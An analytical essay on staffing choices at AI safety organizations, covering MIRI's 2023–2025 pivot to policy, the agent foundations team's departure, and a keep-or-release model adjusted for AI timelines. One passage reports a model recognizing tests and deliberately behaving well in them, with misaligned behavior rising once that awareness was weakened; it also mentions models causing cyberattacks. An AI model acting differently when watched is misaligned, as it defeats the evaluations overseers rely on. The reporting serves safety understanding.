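By 2023, MIRI's leaders had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but more hope of persuading people to stop. Some of them had not expected GPT-4 to be so capable, or the public and policymakers to take the risk of extinction so seriously. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

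MIRI therefore adopted a new main goal of achieving an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Communications work would support that goal, and research would probably be a lower priority than policy or communications.

Malo Bourgon, who had handled much of MIRI's day-to-day management for years, took over its leadership from Soares. In MIRI's announcement, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths. MIRI hired outsiders to manage both of its main areas of work. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, had led large engineering teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counselor. Lisa Thiergart, the new research manager, came from machine learning laboratories and startups. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon still disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each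 a separate budget for it.

Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. In a note attached to the strategy update, she argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should employ more empirical researchers. She wanted them to do technical work that regulators could use, such as developing scientifically sound ways to measure safety, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could help. In her view, government science advisers and AI companies needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones.

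Her proposal amounts to moving researchers into technical governance, which would have used more of their knowledge than a public campaign could. But MIRI's leaders had little hope that research would succeed without a halt, so they could accept being less good at the new work. MIRI eventually adopted part of her idea by setting up a technical governance team, but it did not keep its agent foundations researchers.

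### The departure of the agent foundations team

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024, and its members planned to continue as independent researchers. In its newsletter, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's legal and administrative structure but have its own restricted funding. They decided it made more sense to part ways.

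Some readers of the newsletter raised objections that resemble the case for labor hoarding. One said that a halt in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not support research that it thought somebody would eventually need. Another had drafted an open letter arguing that this kind of research should be ready in case AI tools made rapid progress possible, then decided after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off in an organization that believed in their work.

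Both readers were in effect arguing that p, the chance in the keep-or-release rule that demand for the work would recover, was not zero. If MIRI's policy campaign succeeded, there would be time for slow theoretical research again. But MIRI considered success very unlikely. Soares and Yudkowsky also believed that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to enhance human intelligence, so the posts might have stayed closed for a long time even if the campaign succeeded. Given those beliefs, p was close to zero, and letting the team go was the better choice under the rule. Someone more optimistic about either point could reasonably have kept the team.

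Abram Demski, a member of the team, writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he lost much of his research time in the first half of 2024 to discussions about the decision, and then to grant applications and a job search. By early August he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research. He planned to do so, and invited readers to support him with monthly donations.

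The team also had trouble staying together. A reader who was helping its members find an organization to handle their money and administration thought this would work for most of them. But they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a shared research agenda, and another reader doubted that they should try to agree on an agenda. A group that breaks up loses some of its members' shared knowledge even if they all stay in the field.

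Demski does not say exactly how much time he lost. Suppose a researcher loses half of each month for six months, or three months of work. If the employer values the work at $5,000 a month, as in the worked example, the delay costs it $15,000 and raises the release cost from $20,000 to $35,000. Someone who still values the work at $18,000 a month would put the loss at $54,000. A quicker decision would have saved some of this time but given the team less chance to argue for an alternative.

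### New teams and new money

MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring and training people for its communications and technical governance teams. In December, a reader complained that MIRI's end-of-year post gave barely any details of what it had done. A member of the communications staff replied that much of the year's energy had gone into preparation, including hiring, setting up the new teams and moving to a larger office. Those teams' biggest projects appeared in 2025, about two years after MIRI announced its new communications manager.

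MIRI's most visible work was Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI also published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and its technical governance team developed the draft into a fuller international agreement. By the end of 2025, about seven people worked full time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact, but reported that some members of Congress had found the book valuable.

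Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest examples of MIRI researchers who moved into communications. But they were already well known, so their success is weak evidence of how well a less prominent researcher would do in the same job.

The table sets MIRI's spending beside the changes in its staff.

| Year | Spending | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Team at its largest; some researchers leave late in the year |
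| 2022 | $5.4 million | Agent foundations team kept at the same size |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Agent foundations team leaves; new teams hire |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | About seven people in communications, plus the technical governance team |

MIRI tries to keep at least two years of spending in reserve. It had about $16 million at the end of 2024 and expected to have $10 million a year later. Its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed $16 million in reserve and set out to raise the missing $6 million. MIRI says reserves allow it to hire with more confidence, start long projects, and balance fundraising against its other priorities. These are mostly reasons to prepare for growth. MIRI doesn't list keeping surplus staff through a slump as a reason, although the same money would make that possible.

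The fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, brought in $3.4 million. About $1.8 million came from roughly 350 donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match donations up to that amount. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These donations roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

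MIRI had worried that people who had paid for alignment research would not pay for a policy campaign. In its fundraiser, 155 returning donors gave 62 percent of the money from individuals, and 195 new donors gave the rest. At least some earlier donors therefore kept giving after the change in strategy, but the figures do not show how many stopped. MIRI had to spend two years on the new strategy before it could find out whether donors would support it. A group with smaller reserves would have needed its donors' approval much earlier.

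### Whether MIRI was hoarding labor

The best evidence that MIRI was hoarding labor is its plan at the end of 2020. MIRI had lost confidence in its main program and did not know what would come next, but wanted to keep using the people it had. All of the possible strategies it listed involved more technical research, so it had good reason to expect to need researchers again.

MIRI's researchers would also have been hard to replace. MIRI described its research positions as "far more unusual and constrained" than those at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Because much of the 2017 program was private, a new researcher could not have learned about it from published papers. The 2020 departures also fit the theory of labor hoarding, because the people who left had specialized in work that MIRI was moving away from.

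Events after 2022 fit the labor hoarding explanation less well. When MIRI started to grow again, it mostly needed people for communications and governance. It spent about a year hiring them from outside and training them, so keeping its researchers had saved it little of that expense. MIRI could still have been hoarding labor if its leaders kept staff for a new technical program that they wrongly expected.

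Hoarding also doesn't explain well why the agent foundations team stayed as long as it did. The team left 42 months after the December 2020 announcement. Hiring and release costs total $140,000 in the worked example, so an organization that expected a 42-month slump should keep a researcher only if doing so loses less than $3,333 a month. A researcher who costs $15,000 a month would have to produce work worth at least $11,667 a month. MIRI's leaders may have expected a shorter wait, but if they didn't, they must have thought the work was worth most of what it cost.

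A simpler explanation is that MIRI kept the team because its leaders still believed in the research. The program that failed in 2020 was a different one, and they lost hope in agent foundations more gradually. When they explained the team's departure, they wrote about how likely the research was to succeed in time and did not mention the cost of rehiring. In a reply to newsletter readers, a MIRI employee wrote that the leadership as a whole no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that he still thought it was good for the work to exist. If the leaders had earlier thought the research was worth its cost, the team was not surplus labor and MIRI was not hoarding it.

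MIRI's financial reserves probably mattered as well. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 let it search for a new strategy for two years without having to persuade donors that it had one. A group with six months of funding would have had to choose much sooner. The reserves are a weaker explanation for which staff MIRI kept. The agent foundations team left in a year that MIRI ended with just over two years of reserves, so its leaders did not keep people simply because they could afford to.

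The evidence on loyalty is the hardest to interpret. MIRI thanked the team warmly for its years of service, spent months on the decision, and looked for ways to avoid a complete break. Managers who dislike dismissing colleagues would do this, but so would managers being careful with an irreversible decision. MIRI has not said that it kept anyone out of kindness, but few employers would announce this, so we can infer little from its silence.

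Labor hoarding plausibly explains part of why MIRI kept staff in 2021 and 2022, when it had talented people and no settled plan. Belief in the research is a better explanation for the agent foundations team, which stayed while its sponsors had some hope for the work and left when they had too little. Internal records could better distinguish these explanations. If MIRI's leaders were hoarding, the records should show that they discussed how hard it would be to rehire particular people and tried hardest to keep those who would be hardest to replace.

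### Redirecting a team in place

Other organizations have handled a change of direction differently, but the documented cases are few and not a random sample. Teams have more reason to write publicly about a pivot that went well, the people who made the decision write most of the accounts, and a group that runs out of money halfway through may never write one. These cases can show that an approach is feasible and what can go wrong with it, but not how often it succeeds or whether another choice would have worked better.

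The least disruptive approach is to keep a team together and give it different problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2025. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, or work out in full how they produce their outputs. It now starts from a practical safety problem and uses whatever method works best, even if it has little to do with interpretability.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, gives two main reasons. AI models had become capable enough to show worrying behavior that researchers could study directly, and progress toward full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. For much of 2024, the team worked on sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. It measured progress by how accurately these tools reconstructed the activity, but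 later decided this was a mistake because better scores did not show whether the tools were useful. When the team tried them on practical tasks, simpler methods often did better.

The team found that its members' skills transferred well. They already knew how to work with a model's internals, investigate an odd behavior in depth, and test competing explanations for it. As an example, the team describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognizing tests and deliberately behaved well in them. Interpretability researchers were able to weaken this awareness without fully understanding the model. When they did so by altering its internal activity, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent.

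Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. Over the past year, it has moved toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less about what they are doing. There have also been more cases of unwanted behavior, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigating these cases often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability researchers.

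Both changes are quite different from a slump in a machine shop, because the employers had plenty of other work that needed the same skills, even though the teams had lost some confidence in a long-term goal or given it less priority. In the rule, v may have gone up. The new work was also similar to the old, since the researchers still study language models, run experiments and write up the results. MIRI, however, wanted to influence governments and had no comparable work for its agent foundations researchers, whose skills were mathematical and philosophical.

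The people who claim that skills transfer well had just made the move themselves and hoped that others would follow. Neither account compares redirected researchers with new hires who had specialized in the new work from the start. Google DeepMind's team chose the Claude success to illustrate its argument, so the example shows that interpretability skills can be very useful for practical safety work but not how often they are.

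### Dissolving a team and reassigning its members

An employer can also break up a team and move its members elsewhere in the company. OpenAI did this twice in 2024. It had launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve the alignment problem for superhuman AI within four years. In May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

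Some of the researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Many others left. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at the company, estimated that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, highly capable AI were still there in August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than as a coordinated protest. OpenAI did not confirm the figures but said it was proud of its safety record.

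In October, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had decided to leave because he thought he could work more freely on industry-wide issues from outside. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterward, citing Brundage's departure and the end of the team.

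Reassignment avoids both the release cost and the replacement cost only if people accept their new jobs. With the worked example's figures and a 12-month slump, a researcher who moves to other useful work costs the organization $60,000. If the researcher resigns immediately, the organization saves the monthly loss but later pays $120,000 to refill the post. If 14 out of 30 resigned, the average cost would be $88,000 per person, well below the $140,000 for releasing and replacing everyone.

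This makes reassignment look attractive even when nearly half the team leaves, but it probably understates the cost of losing people. Those who leave often have the best offers elsewhere, and they may include the senior researchers who supervise everyone else. If a whole team leaves, the employer may also lose the ability to judge whom to hire next.

Kokotajlo's figures don't separate out the resignations caused by the reassignment. They cover all of the company's staff in this area, and some of them left before OpenAI disbanded the team. Several people had lost trust in the company's leadership, and keeping the team together might not have changed their minds. In both cases the leaders left first, so OpenAI was partly dealing with a loss of staff that had already begun. Being allowed to continue similar work may not be enough to keep people who care a great deal about a particular mission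 if they doubt that the company will act on the results.

### Adding a new team beside the old one

An organization that wants to enter a new field can keep its existing staff in their current roles and hire specialists for the new work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that began with technical research, has added technical governance work this way. Nobody has to learn a new profession, and the governance staff can ask the technical researchers whether a proposed safety test would work.

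This approach suits a growing organization that still values its old work. If that work has lost much of its value, the organization pays two teams but gets full value from only one. With a team of five researchers like the one in the worked example, it loses $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year, in addition to the cost of hiring the new team. MIRI was in a similar position in early 2024, when it was building its new teams and still employed its agent foundations researchers. It could have afforded to continue for some time, but its leaders preferred to spend the money on work they had more hope for.

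## How AI timelines change the choice to hire, keep or retrain

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they doubted it would produce significant results in time. Their decision therefore depended on their timelines, meaning their estimates of how long AI will take to become very capable. The keep-or-release rule does not include such estimates because it assumes the organization will still want the post filled after a slump.

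### Adding a time limit to the rule

Let h be the chance, in any given month, that the work stops mattering because advanced AI has arrived. If h is constant, the expected time until then (the horizon) is 1/h months. For an organization with a two-year horizon, h is 1/24, or about 4 percent a month.

A time limit reduces what a replacement is worth. Suppose that once the work recovers, a trained researcher produces V a month, which is more than the wage, w. This good period has a chance, d, of ending in any given month, and the arrival of advanced AI would end it too. Before subtracting the cost of hiring, the organization can expect a surplus from a new hire of

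S = (V − w)/(r + h + d)

This ignores whatever follows the good period. The organization should keep its current researcher through a slump if

w − v < p × min(H, S) + (r + h + p)F

where min(H, S) is the smaller of H and S.

If the organization lets the researcher go and the work recovers, it no longer has to refill the post. It can either pay H for a replacement or leave the post empty and give up S, whichever costs less. The replacement cost therefore changes from H to min(H, S), so losing the researcher can never cost more than S, however hard they would be to replace.

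The release cost, F, is now multiplied by h as well as by r and p. An organization that puts off dismissing someone may never have to, because AI may end the job first. If h is zero and a replacement would be worth hiring, the rule is the same as before.

### The example at 18, 12 and 6 months

The researcher in the worked example costs $15,000 a month and currently produces work worth $5,000 a month. H is $120,000, F is $20,000, r is zero, and the slump is expected to last 12 months, so p is 1/12. Now assume that the researcher's work will be worth $25,000 a month after the slump and that the good period will last three years on average, so d is 1/36. These figures are still illustrative.

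With no time limit, S is $10,000 × 36, or $360,000, which is three times the replacement cost H. S falls to $120,000, equal to H, when h + d is 1/12. Since d is 1/36, h is then 1/18, which corresponds to a horizon of 18 months. New hiring does not repay its cost if the horizon is shorter than that.

The organization should keep its current researcher if the total in the table is more than the monthly loss of $10,000.

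| Horizon | S | p × min(H, S) | (h + p)F | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $360,000 | $10,000 | $1,667 | $11,667 | Keep |
| 36 months | $180,000 | $10,000 | $2,222 | $12,222 | Keep |
| 18 months | $120,000 | $10,000 | $2,778 | $12,778 | Keep |
| 12 months | $90,000 | $7,500 | $3,333 | $10,833 | Keep, narrowly |
| 6 months | $51,429 | $4,286 | $5,000 | $9,286 | Release |

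In the 12-month case, there is a 1/12 chance each month that the slump ends and a 1/12 chance that AI arrives. Keeping the researcher therefore costs $10,000 a month for an average of six months, or $60,000. Releasing the researcher costs $20,000 immediately. There is also an even chance that the slump ends first and the organization misses out on a $90,000 surplus, which adds an expected $45,000. The total is $65,000, so keeping the researcher saves $5,000.

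At six months, keeping the researcher costs $40,000 and releasing them costs about $37,000. The break-even horizon is a little over nine months.

These results assume that the organization avoids the release cost if AI arrives. If it would still have to pay severance and close the post, h no longer multiplies F, and the total at 12 months falls to $9,167. Releasing the researcher is then cheaper, and the break-even horizon rises to about 14 months. A manager with a horizon of around a year should therefore find out what the organization would owe its staff if it closed.

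### Why hiring suffers first

As AI timelines shorten, the minimum value of work needed to justify hiring a new researcher rises much faster than the minimum needed to justify keeping a current one.

| Horizon | Keep if work is worth more than | Hire if work is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $3,333 a month | $18,333 a month |
| 18 months | $2,222 a month | $25,000 a month |
| 12 months | $4,167 a month | $28,333 a month |
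| 6 months | $5,714 a month | $38,333 a month |

As in Oi's model, the organization has already paid the cost of hiring its current researcher, but it would have to recover the cost of a new hire in whatever time remains. A moderately short horizon slightly strengthens the case for keeping the researcher, because there is less time for the wages saved by letting them go to make up for the release cost.

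The 18-month threshold depends heavily on ramp-up time. By the earlier estimates, replacing someone costs $91,000 if the new hire takes six months to ramp up and $166,000 if they take twelve. Hiring repays that cost only if the horizon is longer than 12 months in the first case and 31 months in the second. An organization that expects advanced AI in two years can therefore justify hiring someone who learns the job in six months, but not someone who needs a year.

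The threshold also relies on two simplifications. It counts the full hiring cost H even if AI arrives while the new person is still learning, which makes hiring look worse than it is. But the estimate of H is too low because it values lost output at $18,000 a month, although the work is now worth $25,000. At an 18-month horizon, the two errors nearly cancel out. Correcting both, with an eight-month ramp-up, gives an H of about $117,000.

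### Keep, retrain, or release and hire

Retraining is also an investment, and it has to pay for itself within the same horizon. Suppose that governance work gains value while technical research is in a slump, and the organization can afford only one post. A trained person's governance work is now worth $25,000 a month and will stay at that level for three years on average. The organization has three options:

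- It can keep the researcher in technical work, which has a 1/12 chance each month of recovering to $25,000.
- It can retrain the researcher for technical governance, which costs $75,000 by the earlier estimate.
- It can release the researcher and hire a policy specialist, which costs $111,000.

Retraining the researcher has an expected net value of S − $75,000, and releasing them and hiring a replacement has one of S − $111,000. Keeping the researcher loses $10,000 a month in exchange for a chance of S later, so its expected net value is (pS − $10,000)/(h + p).

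| Horizon | Keep | Retrain | Release and hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $240,000 | $285,000 | $249,000 |
| 36 months | $45,000 | $105,000 | $69,000 |
| 18 months | $0 | $45,000 | $9,000 |
| 12 months | −$15,000 | $15,000 | −$21,000 |
| 6 months | −$23,000 | −$24,000 | −$60,000 |

Retraining is the best choice at every horizon of 12 months or longer, and it pays for itself beyond about nine and a half months. At six months, releasing the researcher and leaving the post empty costs $20,000, slightly less than any of the three options. The difference is too small to settle the question, because the table includes the full cost of training even if AI arrives halfway through. Correcting for this would put retraining slightly ahead.

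The ranking changes if the pivot penalty is permanent and the researcher's governance work stays 10 percent less valuable than a specialist's. Retraining is then better at horizons shorter than 24 months, and releasing the researcher to hire a specialist is better at longer ones. A specialist costs more at the start, and the organization recovers that cost gradually through better work each month. An organization that expects advanced AI soon should therefore be more willing to retrain a current employee who would be competent at governance work but not as good as a specialist.

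Moving to policy advocacy is a bigger change for the researcher. By the earlier estimate, retraining costs $150,000, which the organization recoups only if the horizon is longer than about 26 months. Hiring a specialist costs $39,000 less than retraining at any horizon. But if the horizon is shorter than about 14 months, even hiring a specialist is worse than keeping the researcher in technical work and hoping that it recovers.

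### What current forecasts imply for h

Forecasters usually give a date by which they think AI has an even chance of reaching some milestone. If h is constant, the horizon is about 1.44 times the wait until that date, because AI might take much longer. An even chance within 14 months implies a horizon of about 20 months.

Some of the shortest recent estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. A better-than-even chance by the end of 2027 implies a horizon of less than 20 months, close to the point where new hiring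 stops being worthwhile in the example.

They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which implies a horizon of 13 to 32 months.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey from the spring, suggests a far longer wait. It asked when most of its expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Half of that 80 percent gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, which corresponds to a horizon of nearly 50 years. S would then be about $340,000 instead of $360,000, so an organization that believed the panel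 could ignore h.

Recent experience favors the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. The expert survey also ended in May, months before some of the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts became available.

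The right value of h also depends on the job. A superhuman AI researcher could make a technical researcher's work redundant while legislators still wanted to talk to a person. Governance staff may also influence h. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but some governance staff are trying to slow it. If they succeed, the organization will have more time to benefit from everyone it employs.

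### When the evidence keeps changing

Organizations often change staffing plans because their timelines have changed. A group that expects AI in two years may decide that a slow research program is worthless, then value it again if progress stalls. If evidence about timelines often reverses, a slump in the work's value will probably end soon, which the rule represents as a high p.

Suppose the expected length of a slump falls from 12 months to six, so that p is 1/6. At a six-month horizon, the right-hand side of the rule rises from $9,286 to $15,238, and the organization should now keep the researcher. Frequent reversals would also shorten the good periods. But even if those lasted only six months on average, the right-hand side would be $11,667, still enough to justify keeping the researcher.

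Hiring would make no sense under the same conditions. If good periods last six months, S is at most $60,000 even without a time limit, which is half the cost of a replacement. An organization whose priorities keep changing should therefore keep its specialists and avoid hiring new ones for whichever kind of work currently looks best.

Leaders still cannot assume they will return to their old view. But if surprises are frequent, there is a good chance that one will soon make the work valuable again. If the news is bad instead, the organization can let the researcher go later.

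In 2026, however, most of the evidence pointed to shorter timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful for programming that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 percent. By November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

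An organization that treated each of these changes as temporary would have waited for a reversal that did not come. If the expected slump is 24 months instead of 12, the total at a 12-month horizon is $6,250, well below the $10,000 monthly loss. Leaders can roughly estimate p by writing down their timelines every few months and counting how often they return to an earlier view.

### If the date is more certain

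A constant h means that the chance of AI arriving in a given month, if it has not arrived before then, is always the same. Many forecasters expect this chance to rise. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI now speeds up the research that improves it. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

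Suppose instead that AI is certain to arrive in exactly 12 months, the opposite extreme from a constant h. Keeping the researcher then costs about $17,000 more than releasing them, whereas it saved $5,000 with a constant h and the same expected wait. With a constant h, the organization has a 37 percent chance of having more than 12 months left and a 14 percent chance of having more than 24. Much of the benefit of keeping the researcher comes from those cases, which a fixed date rules out.

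A fixed date also reverses the order in which hiring and keeping stop being worthwhile. If the work is valuable today, hiring someone is worthwhile as long as the date is at least 15 months away. Keeping a researcher through a 12-month slump is worthwhile only if the date is at least 20 months away, because the slump takes up much of the time in which the organization could benefit.

Real forecasts fall in between, since even people who think AI will probably arrive in 2027 usually allow for a much later date. The claim that short timelines hurt hiring first is therefore most likely to hold when leaders are very unsure of the date. Leaders who are confident of a date should count the months left after the slump.

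### If money loses value or the work gains it

The rule measures everything in money, but the value of a dollar to an AI safety organization may change as advanced AI approaches. A group with $3 million in reserve and a year left before advanced AI arrives may not find good uses for all the money. Paying a salary might then mean giving up only a weak project, or none.

Suppose the best alternative use of money in the example becomes half as good. The researcher's current work is then worth $10,000 a month instead of $5,000, and the monthly loss falls to $5,000. The organization should keep the researcher even at a six-month horizon. An opening in the legislature, like the one in the earlier example, would have the opposite effect.

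Some work also becomes more valuable near the end of the timeline. A company about to hand most of its research over to AI might need people who can test whether the system can be trusted, and governments might want urgent technical advice. With a six-month horizon, the organization should keep the researcher if their work will be worth at least $26,667 a month when demand returns, only 7 percent more than in the example. To justify hiring someone new, that person's work would have to be worth at least $38,333 a month.

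Even that comparison overstates the case for hiring. If a new hire needs eight months to ramp up and AI is six months away, they would probably still be learning when it arrived, whereas the current researcher could start immediately. An organization that expects a late surge in demand for a skill therefore has a good reason to hoard researchers who have it. This argument does not apply to work that takes years to produce results, such as the agent foundations research MIRI dropped.

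### If AI takes over the research gradually

AI has already taken over part of the work, although the rule treats the arrival of advanced AI as a single event. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the share in February at less than 1 percent and describes the method. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

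AI "leads" work when it does most of it while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it entirely on its own. The 26 percent figure for work led by AI therefore does not mean that Anthropic needs 26 percent fewer researchers. It also describes one company's work on its own models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the figures would probably change if AI companies coordinated on the pace of development.

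Gradual automation can discourage hiring as much as a short horizon does. Suppose there is no sudden arrival, but AI gradually takes over a researcher's work, reducing its value by 3 percent a month during the good period. After 17 months, the work is worth less than the wage. This decline lowers S from $360,000 to about $67,000, the same as with a sudden arrival and a horizon of about eight months. Neither hiring a replacement nor keeping the current researcher through a 12-month slump would be worth the cost. The 3 percent rate is illustrative because nobody has published a measured rate for safety research.

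Researchers who mainly carry out other people's plans face the greatest risk. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing goals. That gap may be closing. Another Anthropic experiment compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

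Hiring at Anthropic has changed in the same direction. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and that hiring managers increasingly emphasized judgment and autonomy over technical expertise. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees could not keep up with the output, which would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week to read, so they built tools to monitor the agents.

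These changes could make some researchers much more valuable. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup, according to a summary by Globaia. Most of this came from AI helping human researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

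Cotra infers that individual researchers must be working much faster than the overall figure suggests, perhaps ten times as fast, because computing power also limits progress. If AI safety researchers gained even a fraction of that speed, those who can choose good questions and notice when an agent has gone wrong would produce more each month. In the example, raising V from $25,000 to $35,000 doubles S at every horizon. Hiring such a person would then pay off with a horizon of only about seven months.

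An organization deciding whether to keep a technical researcher should estimate separately how much of their value comes from running experiments and how much from choosing which ones to run. It can assume that the value of running experiments will last only a short time or decline. The value of choosing them may last longer, although AI results on choosing research steps suggest that the difference could shrink within a year or two.

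Most AI safety groups will also automate more slowly than Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. A group of ten people doesn't have the computing power to run that many agents or the staff to check their work, so its researchers may keep doing some tasks that AI already leads at a large company. That would give the group a little longer to recover the cost of hiring or retraining someone.

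## Staffing arrangements that make a change of strategy cheaper

With some preparation, an organization can lower the costs in the keep-or-release rule, for example by making replacements easier to train or by having something better for surplus staff to do. Governments and firms have used two such arrangements, short-time work and temporary contracts, widely enough for economists to measure the effects. The evidence on arrangements within AI safety is much thinner, and consists mostly of managers' opinions and figures that programs publish about themselves.

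### Shorter hours instead of layoffs

Under short-time work, a firm cuts its employees' hours and pay during a slump, and the government makes up much of the lost pay. This lowers w in the rule. If the researcher in the worked example worked 40 percent fewer hours for 40 percent less pay, and the value of the work fell in proportion, the monthly loss would drop from $10,000 to $6,000, and the break-even slump would lengthen from 14 months to 23.

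Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, studied an Italian scheme that replaces about 80 percent of lost pay, up to a cap, usually for a year. To use it, a firm needed more than 15 full-time-equivalent employees and had to belong to certain administrative categories dating from the 1970s. They compared firms just above and just below the size threshold in the eligible categories, then subtracted the same difference among firms in ineligible categories in the same industries. This removes other effects of size, such as Italy's stricter dismissal rules for firms with more than 15 employees.

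Firms that used the subsidy scheme after 2008 cut hours per employee by 40 percent and employed about 45 percent more people than they otherwise would have. Most of the difference in employment came from fewer departures. These effects disappeared as soon as the subsidy ended.

The scheme also attracted many weak firms. Firms in the bottom quarter for productivity before the crisis were almost four times as likely to use it as those in the top quarter. The scheme did not improve these weak firms' chances of survival, and three years later their workers had the same employment and earnings as workers laid off by similar firms. At the more productive firms, workers on short hours ended up significantly better off than those who had lost their jobs.

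One likely reason is that employers paid a fee of only 3 to 4.5 percent of the subsidy, so a firm with poor prospects had little reason not to apply. Italian firms had also expected the slump to be brief, but a second recession followed, so their estimate of p in the rule was too high.

According to Bocconi University, Giupponi and Landais recommend that firms pay part of the cost, so that the scheme attracts firms willing to contribute. A funder who offers to support surplus researchers could likewise pay only half of each salary. An organization that refuses to pay the other half probably doesn't value the researcher much, although a very poor one might simply be unable to pay.

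Evidence from other countries is mixed. Using data on all French establishments in 2008–09, *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* finds that the subsidy saved jobs at firms with large falls in revenue, while less affected firms took the money and cut hours without saving any jobs. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) studies a German reform in December 2012 that unexpectedly raised the maximum length of support from six months to 12. Workers at firms that got the extension were about as likely to be out of work a year later as workers at firms that had started short-time work too early to qualify.

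Brinkmann and colleagues think German firms needed the extension less because they could adjust pay. Over four years, wages grew by up to 5.9 percentage points less at firms without the extension. Italian firms have less freedom to adjust pay because industry-wide agreements set minimum pay for nearly every job. A small AI safety group can usually negotiate hours and pay with each employee, so it may not need a subsidy to reduce w. But it can't reduce pay very far if an AI company is offering more.

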